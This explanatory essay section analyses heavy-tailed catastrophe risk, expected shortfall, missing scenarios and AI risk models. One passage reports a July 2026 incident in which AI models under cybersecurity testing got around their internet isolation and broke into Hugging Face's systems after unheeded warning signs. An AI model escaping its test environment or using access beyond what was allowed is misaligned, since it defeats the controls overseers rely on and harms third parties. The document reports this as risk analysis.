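How much the worst outcomes add to expected harm depends on how quickly events become rarer as they grow more severe. Joining two forecasts with a straight line on logarithmic axes assumes that severity follows a *power law*, or Pareto distribution. If every event kills at least $L$ people, the probability that an event kills more than $x$ is

$$P(X > x) = \left(\frac{L}{x}\right)^{\alpha}$$

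where $\alpha$ is the tail exponent. A tenfold increase in deaths makes events 3.2 times rarer with an exponent of 0.5, ten times rarer with 1 and 32 times rarer with 1.5.

Exponential growth that stops at a random time can produce a power law. Suppose a harm doubles every day until somebody stops it, and the chance of stopping it is 50 per cent each day. Each further doubling is then half as likely as the one before, which gives an exponent of 1. If the daily chance is 30 per cent, the exponent is about 0.5. Taleb (2020) makes a similar point in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* about epidemics, whose death tolls can follow a power law even though extreme growth rates are very rare.

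### Which severities make up the mean

If the exponent $\alpha$ is above 1, the mean is $\alpha L/(\alpha - 1)$. For events that kill at least 1,000 people, an exponent of 1.5 gives a mean of 3,000 deaths. If the exponent is 1 or lower, the mean is infinite. With an exponent of 1, events with 10,000 to 100,000 deaths are ten times rarer than events with 1,000 to 10,000, but also ten times as deadly, so both ranges add the same amount to the mean. Each further tenfold range adds that amount again, and the ranges go on forever, so the total has no limit.

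No disaster can kill more people than are alive, and a cap on deaths makes the mean finite. The table shows how much each range contributes to the mean if every event kills between 1,000 and 1 billion people. The last two rows give the mean with the cap at 1 billion and at 8 billion, roughly the world's population.

| Deaths per event | Exponent 0.5 | Exponent 1 | Exponent 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
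| 1,000 to 10,000 | 0.2% | 16.7% | 68.4% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 0.7% | 16.7% | 21.6% |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 2.2% | 16.7% | 6.8% |
| 1 million to 10 million | 6.8% | 16.7% | 2.2% |
| 10 million to 100 million | 21.6% | 16.7% | 0.7% |
| 100 million to 1 billion | 68.4% | 16.7% | 0.2% |
| Mean deaths, cap of 1 billion | 1 million | 13,800 | 2,997 |
| Mean deaths, cap of 8 billion | 2.8 million | 15,900 | 2,999 |

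With an exponent of 0.5, only about 1 event in 460 kills more than 100 million people, but these events account for 68 per cent of the mean. A safeguard that prevented all of these events and no others would cut expected harm by about two-thirds. With an exponent of 1.5, the same safeguard would cut it by 0.2 per cent. The exponent therefore determines whether an estimate of expected harm mostly reflects common accidents or the worst cases.

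A lower exponent also makes the mean more sensitive to the cap. Raising the cap from 1 billion to 8 billion deaths nearly triples the mean when the exponent is 0.5 but hardly changes it when the exponent is 1.5. An analyst using a low exponent therefore has to decide whether the worst possible event kills an eighth of humanity or everyone, which no record of past events can settle. The exponents implied by expert forecasts of AI catastrophes were all well below 1, although the forecasts are too inconsistent to be good evidence of the true value.

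### Why past losses give too low an average

Suppose that the exponent is 0.5 and the cap is 1 billion, so the true mean is 1 million deaths, and that 1,000 historians each have a separate record of 20 events. About 880 would get an average below 1 million, and half would get less than about 70,000. A few would have an event with hundreds of millions of deaths in their record and get an average of 10 million or more. These few raise the average of all the estimates to about 1 million, so the method is right on average, but an estimate from a single record, which is all humanity has, is usually too low.

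Epidemic death tolls are an example of heavy-tailed losses. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) covers 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000 and the mean was 4.9 million. Four epidemics (the Plague of Justinian, the Black Death, the Spanish flu and HIV/AIDS) caused more than four-fifths of the deaths.

To estimate the true mean, they used extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that deals with the largest observations. They first had to allow for the cap, which they set at the 2020 world population of 7.7 billion. They replaced each death toll $y$ with

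$$\varphi(y) = L - H \ln\left(\frac{H-y}{H-L}\right)$$

where $L$ is the smallest toll and $H$ is the cap. This barely changes ordinary death tolls but stretches those near the cap towards infinity. A toll of 100 million becomes about 101 million, while a toll of 7 billion becomes about 18.5 billion. On the stretched scale there is no cap, so they could fit a power-law tail and then convert the result back to real deaths.

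The fitted exponent was about 0.6 for epidemics that killed more than 200,000 people. The estimated mean for these epidemics was 20.1 million deaths, while the recorded mean was 13.9 million. For all epidemics, the estimated mean was 7 million and the recorded mean was 4.9 million. But Cirillo and Taleb's standard error implies a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.4 to 1.7 for the exponent, so 2,400 years of data are not enough to tell whether the worst epidemics or the ordinary ones make up most of the mean.

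The gap between the true mean and the recorded mean is wider for wars. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 565 armed conflicts since AD 1 and again found an exponent of about 0.6. After scaling death tolls to the modern world population, they estimated the true mean at 1.85 to 2.9 times the recorded mean, depending on the cut-off for the smallest wars included. At one cut-off, raising the cap on deaths from 7.2 billion to 9 billion increased the estimated mean from 36.9 million to 40.4 million deaths.

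### The dispute over fitting tails to sparse data

A log-normal distribution, which always has a finite mean, also fits the epidemics. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, compared it with a power law on the same 72 epidemics. The log-normal fitted better in a statistical test, except when he limited the comparison to the 21 epidemics with more than 350,000 deaths. The power law's exponent was about 0.34 for epidemics above 33,000 deaths and rose as he raised that cut-off, as it would if the data were log-normal.

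Cirillo and Taleb had already tested whether errors in the historical records could change their result. In one test they altered every death toll at random by up to 20 per cent, and in another they removed up to seven epidemics. In both, the exponent still indicated an infinite mean. Errors in the records are therefore unlikely to explain the result, but the tests don't show that a power law is the right kind of curve, which is what Corral questions.

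But a finite mean can still be much higher than the average in the record. The log-normal distribution that Corral fitted has a mean of about 25 million deaths, five times the recorded average. More than half of that comes from impossible epidemics that kill more people than are alive. Leaving these out reduces the mean to about 11 million, which is still more than twice the recorded average and higher than Cirillo and Taleb's estimate. Corral disagrees with Cirillo and Taleb about the mathematics of the tail, but both fitted curves imply that epidemics are deadlier on average than the record suggests.

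### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2009) argued that limited data can undermine cost-benefit analysis itself. His "dismal theorem", which he applied to climate change, concerns how much people today should give up to provide one more unit of consumption in the distant future. He starts from the common assumption that extra consumption is worth more to poorer people. If consumption today is 1 and future consumption is $C$, he takes the value of an extra unit in the future to be $C^{-\eta}$. With $\eta = 2$, which he considers plausible, a future society with half our consumption would value an extra unit four times as much as we do, and one with a hundredth of our consumption would value it 10,000 times as much.

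Nobody knows how rich or poor the future will be, so the next step is to average over the possibilities. Writing $Y = \ln C$ for the growth of consumption after any damage from climate change, the amount people should give up today is

$$E[M] = \beta\, E\left[e^{-\eta Y}\right]$$

where $\beta$ is a discount for the passage of time. If $Y$ follows a bell curve with a known mean $\mu$ and a known standard deviation $s$, the answer is finite:

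$$E[M] = \beta \exp\left(-\eta\mu + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2 s^2\right)$$

It is finite because very poor futures become improbable faster than the value of an extra unit rises.

In practice, people have to estimate $s$ from a limited number of observations. Averaging over the possible values of $s$ turns the bell curve into a Student-t distribution, which looks similar in the middle but has much heavier tails. For example, a result at least six standard deviations below the mean has a probability of about 1 in a billion if $s$ is known, but about 1 in 15,000 if $s$ is estimated from ten observations.

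As $Y$ falls, the value of an extra unit still grows exponentially, but the probability now shrinks only as a power of $Y$. The exponential growth eventually outpaces the decline in probability, so $E[M]$ is infinite. More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number of them makes $E[M]$ finite.

Weitzman doesn't think anyone should pay an infinite amount, so he adds a floor below which consumption can't fall. He derives the floor from the value society places on its survival. If that value is 100 times yearly consumption per person, roughly the usual estimate for an individual life, the floor is about 1 per cent of today's consumption. If it is 1,000 times, the floor is about 0.1 per cent. Weitzman's theorem is that $E[M]$ grows without limit as the value of survival rises and the floor drops.

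A small probability of reaching the floor can then dominate the calculation. With a floor of 1 per cent, a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching it adds as much to $E[M]$ as the certainty of staying as rich as we are today. With a floor of 0.1 per cent, a 1 in a million chance adds the same amount.

### Replies to the theorem

William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economics of climate change, agrees in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the choice of probability distribution is important. But he says that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations don't meet. He explains elsewhere that an infinite expected loss requires unlimited exposure as well as a fat tail.

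Nordhaus also objected to the assumption that the value of extra consumption rises without limit as people become poorer. Weitzman (2009) replied in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* that Nordhaus uses the same kind of utility function in all his models. If the function gives absurd results for extreme poverty, those models also depend on an assumption that nobody has tested at such low levels of consumption.

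Other critics said that a theory with an infinite answer must be wrong. Weitzman agreed that analysts can easily remove the infinity by adding a floor or cutting off the distribution. The result is then a very large number that depends on where they put the floor or cut-off, and they have little basis for that choice.

The most practical objection is that society can watch what happens and change course before a disaster. Weitzman doubted this would work for the climate, because about 35 per cent of any carbon dioxide added to the atmosphere is still there after 100 years and about 20 per cent after 1,000. Watching and changing course works well for harm that builds up slowly and is easy to reverse, but not for a catastrophe that comes without warning.

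Nordhaus is right that the infinite result needs special conditions. Expected deaths, for example, can't be infinite, because the world's population caps them. But part of Weitzman's argument doesn't depend on the infinite result. Anyone who estimates the spread of outcomes from a few observations should expect a heavier tail than the fitted curve shows, and the final answer may depend mostly on what they assume about extremes. Weitzman wanted economists to keep using cost-benefit analysis, but to try many assumptions about extreme outcomes and tell policymakers how much the answer changes.

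### Value at risk, return period and expected shortfall

Banks, insurers and engineers often describe bad years directly instead of relying on the mean. *Value at risk* is the amount of harm that a year has no more than a stated probability of exceeding. At the 99 per cent level, that probability is 1 per cent. *Expected shortfall* is the average harm in the worst 1 per cent of years, or another stated fraction. The *return period* of a given severity is the average time between events at least that severe.

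A return period is the reciprocal of an exceedance frequency. Events with at least a million deaths have a return period of 10,000 years at System B and 10 million years at System C, and they never happen at System A. But the average wait is a poor predictor of the next one. In Cirillo and Taleb's data, wars with at least 5 million deaths began on average 93 years apart, and the gaps typically differed from that average by 114 years. Sixty years without such a war is therefore very weak evidence that the world has become more peaceful. *Forecasting (2020)*, a review of forecasting research, draws the same conclusion about a few decades of relative peace.

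The other two measures give these results for the three systems, in deaths per year:

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value at risk, 99% | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected shortfall, 99% | about 440 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Value at risk, 99.999% | 800 | 1 million | 0 |
| Expected shortfall, 99.999% | about 810 | 1 million | 10 million |

System A has more than four events in only about 0.4 per cent of years, so its value at risk at the 99 per cent level is 400 deaths. Systems B and C have no deaths in well over 99 per cent of years, so their value at risk is zero. A regulator who used only this measure would call System A the most dangerous and the other two safe.

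Value at risk can also miss a danger when systems are assessed separately that shows up when they are assessed together. Suppose two independent systems each have a 0.6 per cent chance a year of killing a million people. Each has a value at risk of zero at the 99 per cent level. The chance that at least one of them causes such a disaster is about 1.2 per cent, so their combined value at risk is a million deaths.

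Expected shortfall is a better measure because it counts all the deaths in the worst years. It shows that B and C have far worse bad years than A. But at the 99 per cent level it is the same for B and C. For both systems, the worst 1 per cent of years includes every year with a disaster, and the other years in it have no deaths. Both average 100 deaths a year, so expected shortfall is 100/0.01 = 10,000 deaths for each, whatever the size of the disaster.

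A stricter level of 99.999 per cent separates them, with an expected shortfall of about 1 million deaths for B and 10 million for C. C's figure is still only a hundredth of the billion deaths its disaster would cause. To show the full billion, the analyst would have to look at only the worst 1 in 10 million years or an even smaller fraction. Choosing that level requires knowing roughly how rare the disaster is, which is usually unknown for a disaster that has never happened.

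With a power-law tail, expected shortfall also depends heavily on the exponent $\alpha$. The average harm among outcomes above a high threshold $u$ is $\alpha u/(\alpha-1)$, which is three times the threshold for an exponent of 1.5 and 11 times for an exponent of 1.1. For an exponent of 1 or below, the average is infinite unless harm is capped. Expected shortfall focuses on the worst years, but for a heavy-tailed risk it is no easier to estimate than the mean.

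### Perrier's tail model for AI

The SaferAI researchers recommend modelling heavy tails separately, but there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate an exponent. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, tries to derive the shape of the tail from theory. In this model, whether an AI system stays safe depends on a single changing quantity, such as the computing power used for training or the intensity of attacks on the system. The system remains in a safe state and causes no loss until that quantity passes a critical value. It then jumps abruptly to a different state, and the loss may be enormous.

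In the model, a large loss can't happen unless the controlling quantity passes its critical value, so the probability of a large loss is no higher than the probability of crossing. If a developer could show that the chance of crossing was 1 in 100,000 a year, the annual chance of a catastrophe of this kind would be no higher. Perrier also claims that the two probabilities are effectively equivalent for very large losses, and that the losses approximately follow a power law.

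The argument for these further claims is inconsistent. The main theorem assumes that the margin by which the quantity must pass its critical value shrinks to zero as the loss grows, but a later formula in the proof has this margin growing with the loss. If it grows, passing the critical value slightly causes only a small loss, and the chance of a huge loss depends on how likely the quantity is to pass it by a large amount.

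The model then produces heavy-tailed losses only if the analyst assumes a heavy-tailed input. In Perrier's main example, the system's new state is proportional to the square root of the overshoot. If the loss is the square of that state, which is one of the paper's options, the loss is proportional to the overshoot. A bell curve for the controlling quantity would then give the losses a thin tail, while a power law would give them a heavy one.

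The paper has no data to choose between these cases, and Perrier notes the "dearth of empirical data on AI risk". It doesn't identify a controlling quantity in any real AI system or estimate a critical value, and it leaves to future work the task of connecting the equations to how AI systems behave.

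## Missing scenarios and errors in the risk model

Every measure of risk is calculated from a list of scenarios, and any scenario missing from the list counts as zero. Suppose analysts rate an AI system exactly like System B, with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing a million people, but overlook a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing 10 million. Including the missing scenario would add 100 expected deaths a year, doubling the expected harm, and would extend the exceedance curve from 1 million deaths to 10 million. If a regulator allowed events with 10 million deaths no more than once in a million years, the system would pass, although the true frequency is ten times the limit. Fitting a heavy tail to known events doesn't solve this, because it allows for larger versions of those events but not for other kinds of events.

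### Adding imagined events to observed ones

People who list possible disasters tend to assume that the worst one so far is the worst there can be, which Taleb calls the Lucretius problem. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes to counter this for AI by writing new scenarios. It divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. Once a scenario moves an event out of the third group, experts can estimate its frequency and cost.

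A US terrorism insurance programme already does something similar. In one exercise, it asked insurers to estimate their losses from a kind of attack that had never happened, in which a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a particular Tuesday, with the wind from the south-west. The estimates had to cover damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

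Carpenter and colleagues represent losses with a *Lévy process*, a standard model for a quantity that drifts steadily, fluctuates at random and occasionally jumps:

$$X_t = \alpha t + \sigma w(t) - \sum_{n=1}^{N_t} Z_n$$

Here $\alpha t$ is the drift, $\sigma w(t)$ is the random fluctuation, and each of the $N_t$ catastrophes up to time $t$ causes a loss $Z_n$. If catastrophes arrive at a yearly rate $\lambda$ and each causes a loss of $\xi$ on average, the expected loss from catastrophes is $\lambda\xi$ a year, as in the compound Poisson model. The sum of independent Lévy processes is also a Lévy process, so the total risk can be written as the sum of observed, imagined and unimagined parts.

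The researchers then compare two analysts. One adds the imagined catastrophes to the observed ones and estimates the yearly loss as

$$\lambda_O\xi_O + \lambda_I\xi_I$$

The other makes no organised effort to imagine disasters and notices only a share $\pi$ of the imagined risk, which gives

$$\lambda_O\xi_O + \pi\lambda_I\xi_I$$

An analyst who relies entirely on past events has $\pi = 0$. Suppose observed events cost $5 billion a year, and a scenario that hasn't happened yet would cost $1 trillion and occur once in 100 years, which adds an average of $10 billion a year. An analyst who includes the scenario estimates $15 billion a year, one who includes a fifth of its risk estimates $7 billion, and one who looks only at the past estimates $5 billion. The last two also underestimate the variance, which depends on the square of the loss, so they miss even more of the danger of a very bad year.

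### What the model proves and assumes

The proofs measure the second analyst's error relative to the first analyst's estimate, not the truth. They show, correctly but unsurprisingly, that leaving terms out of a sum of positive numbers gives a smaller total. Whether the larger total is more accurate depends on how good the estimates for the imagined events are.

Carpenter and colleagues assume that errors in the estimated losses average out to zero, so including imagined events adds noise but no bias. But people who estimate unprecedented disasters are often wrong by a factor of ten or more, and such errors don't cancel. If half of the estimates are ten times too high and half are ten times too low, their average is about five times the true value. Including a scenario instead of counting it as zero brings the total closer to the truth only if the estimate is less than double the true value.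 In the example, an estimate of $30 billion a year for the imagined scenario would be $20 billion too high, while leaving it out would make the total only $10 billion too low. Including the scenario may still be wise, even if it makes the total less accurate, if underestimating a catastrophe is worse than overestimating it.

The benefit of writing a scenario also depends on which dangers people would have thought of anyway. It is largest at the start, when few scenarios exist, and shrinks if other analysts gradually notice the same dangers on their own. The researchers recommend writing another scenario as long as the expected gain, including new ideas for preventing the disaster, outweighs the effort of writing and assessing it.

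Several of the model's simplifications matter more for AI than for car bombs. The model assumes that catastrophes occur independently, although one newly discovered software flaw may lead to a series of attacks. It also assumes that listing scenarios doesn't affect which catastrophes occur. An AI system with harmful aims might choose an action because humans had not imagined it, so Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some scenarios private. That would make it harder for outsiders to check them.

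However many scenarios the two analysts write, their estimates still omit the risk from those they didn't imagine. The researchers warn that working through a long list may make someone overconfident and lead them to underestimate the remaining risk. They haven't yet tested their proposal on AI, so the paper gives a reason to try the process but doesn't show how much it would improve an estimate.

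### Why writers should not set the probabilities

Someone who has spent weeks writing a disaster scenario may come to think it likely. Carpenter and colleagues therefore want one organisation to write the scenarios and a separate group of underwriters, who assess risks for insurers, to estimate their probability and cost. The underwriters can decide that a frightening scenario is almost impossible, and the writers don't have to limit themselves to events that the underwriters already consider realistic.

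A good scenario in this scheme includes a point at which somebody could have prevented the disaster. In one example, a terrorist uses an AI model to help make a chemical weapon. One possible safeguard is to alert security agencies when someone makes such a request. The underwriters can then estimate the losses with and without it.

The insurance programme is a precedent for estimating how much harm an AI catastrophe would do, but not how often one would happen. Insurers mainly had to estimate how much an attack would cost, and they have data on buildings and wages for that. Estimating the frequency of an unprecedented AI catastrophe is much harder, and experience in insurance may not help.

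### Paths that a risk model leaves out

Missing paths also affect the risk models that researchers have already built. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* allows for several routes to the same goal, such as tricking an employee or exploiting a software flaw to get into a company's network. If route $j$ succeeds with probability $p_j$ and the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 minus the chance that they all fail. Models of this kind normally include a "leak" term $\ell$ for routes that nobody has modelled:

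$$P = 1 - (1-\ell)\prod_j (1-p_j)$$

The SaferAI researchers set the leak $\ell$ to zero to keep their first version simple, but they acknowledge that the term is important and that they haven't included every path. Leaving it out may not matter much for common attacks. Two routes with chances of 10 and 20 per cent give a total of 28 per cent, and a leak of 5 per cent raises it to 31.6 per cent. For rare events, the leak can make up nearly all of the total. If two known routes each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, a leak of 1 in 1,000 makes the total about 51 times higher.

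They also set the leak to zero for attacks that require several steps, so the model leaves out any way to skip a step. In the earlier example of five stages with a 60 per cent chance each, skipping one stage raises the overall chance from about 8 to 13 per cent. Dividing an attack into finer steps can make this problem worse. An expert who judges the whole attack may allow for unusual methods without naming them, but a model that specifies each step leaves those methods out.

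The SaferAI researchers' choice of scenarios adds another bias, because they favoured common attacks and added only a few novel elements for variety. They mention that AI could bring entirely new combinations of attacker, target and method, such as an AI agent that attacks self-driving cars with a self-spreading program. They defend this bias because their estimates cover only the next 12 months, in which they expect novel scenarios to be a fairly small part of the risk. This assumption is reasonable for the yearly cost of fraud but much less safe for the tail, because the selection method favours kinds of events that have happened before, and the worst AI catastrophes have no precedent.

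### The incident of July 2026

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), AI models undergoing cybersecurity tests in July 2026 got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

The SaferAI method classifies attackers on a scale from amateur hackers to the most capable states. No human chose the target in this incident, so it doesn't fit on the scale. The researchers had named an AI agent as a possible new kind of attacker, so in Carpenter and colleagues' terms the event was already in the imagined group, but the risk model included no frequency or cost for it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also failed to act on signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. More scenarios would have helped only if somebody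 had used them to interpret the warnings.

The incident came nine months after the benchmark results on which SaferAI's cyber estimates were based, so at least one novel kind of attack occurred within the 12-month period. Such attacks could still be a small part of the total, as the researchers claimed, because they measured harm in dollars. An incident would have to cost $5 billion to equal 1 per cent of the $500 billion that Anterola and colleagues use as their baseline for a year of cybercrime. A single event is also weak evidence about frequency. If such incidents arrive at a steady rate, seeing one in a year is compatible with an average of anywhere from about one every 40 years to more than five a year.

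### When the argument itself is wrong

A missing scenario is one of many mistakes that can make a calculated probability too low. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report which puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion gives only the probability *if its argument is sound*. Let $X$ be the catastrophe, and let $A$ mean that the argument is sound. The total probability is

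$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. That possibility adds 1 in a million to the risk, which makes the total about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe happened, the argument would almost certainly have been flawed.

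A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a study estimating that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the rate of serious errors is probably higher, though it may differ between fields.

The correction matters only for very small probabilities. With these figures, it would change a 10 per cent risk only to about 9.99 per cent. System A's average of one accident a year can also be checked against its records. But if the probabilities for Systems B and C came from a safety analysis with the same 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw and the same 1 in 1,000 risk if it is flawed, B's yearly probability would rise from 1 in 10,000 to about 1.01 in 10,000, and its expected harm from 100 deaths a year to 101. C's probability would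 rise from 1 in 10 million to 11 in 10 million, and its expected harm from 100 deaths a year to 1,100. Even someone who gives no extra weight to large disasters would then consider C worse than B.

This result depends heavily on the risk in the flawed case, which is usually the hardest term to estimate. If the analysis is flawed, a million deaths might be plausible while a billion remain far less likely. In the original example, raising the risk in the flawed case from 1 in a million to 1 in 10 raises the total from 2 in a billion to 1 in 10,000. The formula can't supply a reliable probability by itself, but it can show when an argument is too unreliable to support a very low estimate.

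*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research (2017)* cites the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who spoke of probabilities below $10^{-40}$ when discussing whether particle colliders could cause a disaster. The Alignment Research Center got the same figure in its example of a catastrophe detector by multiplying the probabilities of 20 features assumed to be independent. If there is even a 1 in a million chance that those features always become active together, the true probability is at least 1 in 100 million.

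One objection is that an error could just as easily make the risk lower than the report states. Ord and colleagues accept this for ordinary probabilities, but a figure of one in a billion can fall only very slightly, while it could rise a great deal. Another objection is that the possibility of error never disappears, so no argument could show that anything is safe. Ord and colleagues reply that a second, independent argument can greatly reduce the remaining doubt. If each of two arguments has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, both are flawed in only 1 case in a million, and the total in the original example falls to about 2 in a billion. This works only if the arguments don't share assumptions. If both rest on a theory that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the total is at least about 1 in 10 million.

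### Errors in theory, model and calculation

To judge how reliable an argument is, Ord and colleagues suggest looking separately at its theory ($T$), its model ($M$) and its calculations ($C$):

$$P(A) = P(T)\,P(M \mid T)\,P(C)$$

An estimate of the chance that an asteroid will hit Earth depends on a theory of gravity, a model of the positions and speeds of the relevant bodies, and calculations. If the theory has a 99.9 per cent chance of being adequate, the model 95 per cent and the calculations 99 per cent, the argument has only about a 94 per cent chance of being sound. A missing scenario is an error in the model, like leaving out a planet whose gravity would change the asteroid's path. AI risk estimates are especially weak on the model, because experts disagree about which events belong in it.

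Even simple calculations go wrong. Hospital staff make errors in about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses, despite knowing that a patient's life may depend on them. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Ord and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that risk analysts have a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a mistake in each simple calculation. At that rate, an analysis with 1,000 such calculations would have a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one mistake, though many mistakes would be harmless.

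*Dark Speculation* appears to contain an error in its formula for the chance that other analysts notice imagined risks. Carpenter and colleagues claim that organised speculation helps more when this chance starts low. But their formula subtracts the starting value from the highest chance those analysts can reach, so a lower starting value gives a higher initial chance. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a starting value of 10 per cent gives an initial chance of 50 per cent, while one of 40 per cent gives only 20 per cent. The formula therefore implies the opposite of their claim. The error is easy to correct and doesn't affect their main argument, but a similar one in a safety analysis could reverse a decision.

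### Do company frameworks imply too much confidence?

AI companies publish safety frameworks that describe which dangers they test for and how they will respond. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, reviews five of these, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, in versions dated between December 2023 and March 2025. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, published the essay in a series where authors speak only for themselves.

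The critics compare AI development to walking through a minefield. A sensible person avoids the mines they can detect, improves their detector, and takes precautions against mines they can't detect. The critics find the first kind of measure in most frameworks, the second in some, and the third in almost none. Google DeepMind, for example, based its thresholds on the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm. Anthropic promised to make a compelling case that it had evaluated every substantial threat, but it excluded highly persuasive AI from its commitments because the danger was not yet well enough understood. The critics argue that a poorly understood risk should be given a wide range of probabilities rather than left out.

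Collman and colleagues want companies to estimate the total risk, including risks nobody has identified, and to state how much they would accept. A company could object that any number for unidentified risks would be a guess, and that publishing it would suggest false precision. It could also argue that some safeguards work without a complete list of risks. Strong security around a model, for instance, protects against thieves whatever they plan to do with it. Collman and colleagues answer that engineers in mature industries quantify their uncertainty even when they have to guess, and revise the numbers later. They think an extinction-level disaster is very likely, but their objection to an incomplete list doesn't depend on that view.

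Leaving unknown risks out of a model amounts to treating them as zero, but it is hard to say what number should replace the zero. The Good–Turing method, which biologists use to estimate how many species they haven't yet seen, gives a partial answer. The chance that the next observation is of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations. If 10 of 50 recorded AI incidents were each the only one of their kind, there would be about a 20 per cent chance that the next incident would be of a new kind. This estimate depends on how finely people classify incidents and on the future resembling the past. It also doesn't show how severe the new incident would be, so it is better suited to checking how complete a list of risks is than to estimating the risk of catastrophe.

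### Can imagination inflate the risk without limit?

The opposite worry is that anyone can invent disasters, and adding them all would make any technology look intolerable. If underwriters never gave a scenario less than a 1 in 10,000 chance a year, 1,000 separate scenarios would add up to one catastrophe every ten years on average. Detailed stories make such overestimates more likely, because each added detail makes a story less probable but can make it more convincing. The chance of a bomb on a particular Atlanta street corner at 11 a.m. on a particular Tuesday is practically zero, so underwriters have to know which wider class of attacks the story represents.

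*Big Bang, Low Bar (2023)* discusses a related objection known as Pascal's mugging, in which someone claims such enormous stakes that even a tiny probability seems to justify giving in to their demands. It replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This is a fair answer for the broad risks to which experts assign a few per cent, but not for a long list of invented scenarios, each with a tiny, guessed probability.

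Carpenter and colleagues rely on sceptical underwriters to limit the total. Their model averages repeated estimates of the same kind of risk, so one exaggerated figure matters less as others accumulate. If one estimate is 100 times too high and the rest are correct, the average is about 21 times too high after five rounds but only about twice too high after 100. They also assume that underwriters make smaller errors when the imagined disaster is larger. This is doubtful, because larger disasters are usually rarer and leave less evidence for correcting estimates.

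A better check is to compare the list of scenarios with a forecast for the whole class of disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 0.3 per cent chance that AI causes a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2030. If underwriters' estimates for separate scenarios of that size added up to 5 per cent, the total would be about 17 times the panel's forecast, and both groups would need to explain the difference. If the estimates added up to 0.1 per cent, the remaining 0.2 percentage points could serve as a first guess at the probability of the scenarios missing from the list, though this guess would be no more reliable than the panel's forecast.

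## Whether large catastrophes deserve extra weight

People can agree on every scenario and its probability and still disagree about how bad a risk is. Systems A, B and C have the same expected deaths. If everyone on Earth shares the risk equally, each person's yearly chance of dying is also the same under all three systems, about 1 in 80 million. Someone who thinks C is worse than A must therefore believe that it matters how many people die together, or that a billion deaths would cause other harms that the death count leaves out.

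Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, compare risks that have the same expected number of deaths. They define *catastrophe aversion* as a preference for the risk whose possible death tolls are less spread out. Somebody with the opposite preference is catastrophe accepting, and somebody who is indifferent is catastrophe neutral. A common way to express these attitudes is to count $N$ deaths in one event as $N^{\gamma}$ units of harm, or "disutility". If scenario $i$ has frequency $f_i$ and kills $N_i$ people, the yearly total is

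$$\sum_i f_i N_i^{\gamma}$$

An exponent $\gamma$ of 1 is neutral, meaning that disutility grows in proportion to deaths. A higher exponent makes disutility grow faster than deaths, and a lower one makes it grow more slowly.

| Exponent | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 48 | 11 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.2 | 250 | 1,600 | 6,300 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 100 million | 100 billion |

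Raising the exponent from 1 to 1.2 is enough to make C 25 times as bad as A.

Ordinary examples can support either avoiding or accepting a risk that everyone dies at once. The US President and Vice President don't fly together, because one crash could then kill both. But the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and can choose among four aircraft, one of which has a fatal defect that nobody can identify. If each takes a different aircraft, one of them will certainly die and the other three will grieve. If they fly together, they have a three in four chance of all living and a one in four chance of all dying. The expected number of deaths is one either way, and Schelling thought they should fly together. Both choices seem sensible because of how the deaths would affect the survivors.

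### The case for counting every death equally

The argument for neutrality assumes that a death is equally bad however many other people die, that a disaster's harm is the sum of the harm of its deaths, and that a 1 in 1,000 chance of a harm counts a thousandth as much as the harm itself. Anyone who accepts all three premises has to rate A, B and C equally.

In standard cost-benefit analysis, governments multiply the expected number of deaths by a fixed value for preventing one death. Rheinberger and Treich put that value at about $8 million for the US Environmental Protection Agency. By this method, eliminating any of the three systems would be worth $800 million a year.

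Giving large disasters extra weight means accepting more deaths on average. With an exponent of 1.2, a regulator would rather remove System C than 25 copies of System A, although the 25 copies together kill 2,500 people a year and C kills an average of 100. The extra weight also makes the value of a life depend on how many others are in danger. Saving one person from C's disaster would count 25 times as much as saving one person from A's, which would be hard to justify to A's victims.

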